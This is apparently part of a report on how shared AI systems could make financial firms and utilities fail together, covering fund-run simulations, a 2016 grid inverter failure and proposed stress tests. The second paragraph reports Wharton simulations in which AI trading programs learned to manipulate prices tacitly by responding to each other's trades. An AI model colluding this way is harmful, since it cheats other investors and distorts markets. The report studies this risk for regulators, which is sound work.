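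*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated AI agents as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund, where each has a reason to leave early if others are about to. The results depended on the kind of AI. Agents using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, tended to stay or leave together, and sometimes caused a run that the fund's condition did not justify. According to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, the LLM agents did not start unjustified runs, but they differed in their predictions of what the others would do, so withdrawals were partial and harder to predict.

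Trading agents may also learn to cooperate against other investors. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that draws on the *Financial Times*, describes simulations at the Wharton School in which AI programs learned to manipulate prices without communicating, by responding to each other's trades. According to the article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. As long as large firms keep to that policy, these simulations describe a possible future market.

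### Power and water

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a power or water failure that spread because several utilities relied on the same AI. This is weak reassurance, because regulators are only starting to ask utilities which AI systems they use, as the first section described, and an investigator might not know that two utilities shared one.

Power grids have had common-cause failures in ordinary software. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in California caused a fault on a high-voltage line, and solar plants with a combined output of about 1,200 megawatts cut out. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that about 700 megawatts of this was lost because inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, wrongly registered the brief disturbance as a dangerous drop in frequency, when the frequency had hardly changed. Each plant's protection had presumably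 seemed sensible to its engineers when they considered it alone. The grid withstood the loss, but a larger one at a worse moment might have cut off customers.

An AI that many plants used to decide when to disconnect could fail in the same way as the inverters. Its engineers might take longer to find out why, because the inverters followed a definite rule that engineers could inspect and correct. However, an AI trained on records of many disturbances might recognise a false reading that a fixed rule would miss.

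### Stress tests and incident records

Shared software can make organisations fail together, and British financial firms do share AI suppliers. The conclusion that AI will therefore cause a joint failure is an inference, but a reasonable one for errors and outages, which work in much the same way whether or not the software is AI. The case for amplification by AI traders is weaker because it relies on simulations with conflicting results.

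Regulators could simulate an outage at one large supplier by having all its customers switch to their fallbacks on the same day. Testing one customer at a time would not show whether the fallbacks have room for all of them at once. Suppose three cloud companies each carry 100 units of work and have room for 20 more. A single bank can easily move from one to another, but if one company fails, the other two can take only 40 of its 100 units. Breeden wants authorities to treat disruption at many firms at once as more likely, and to develop better stress tests for it.

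To test for shared errors and amplification, regulators could give every large firm's AI the same simulated shock and collect the trades each one proposes. They would then divide the net amount of buying or selling by the total amount traded. The result is 1 if 20 firms each want to sell £100 million of shares, and 0 if ten of them want to buy that amount instead. Repeating the test with different news for each firm would help show whether the firms sell together because they have similar models or similar information. Regulators would also have to feed the resulting price back to the models, since amplification appears only in later rounds.

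Regulators could estimate the missing value of β from incident reports if each report listed the model, its version, the supplier, the data source and the time of the failure. If 10 of 100 reported failures had a shared cause, β would probably lie between 5 and 18 per cent. If none did, β could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three. At that value, two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times might fail together about once in 32,000. Regulators would need about 3,000 reports with no shared cause to support a joint failure rate of even one in 500,000.
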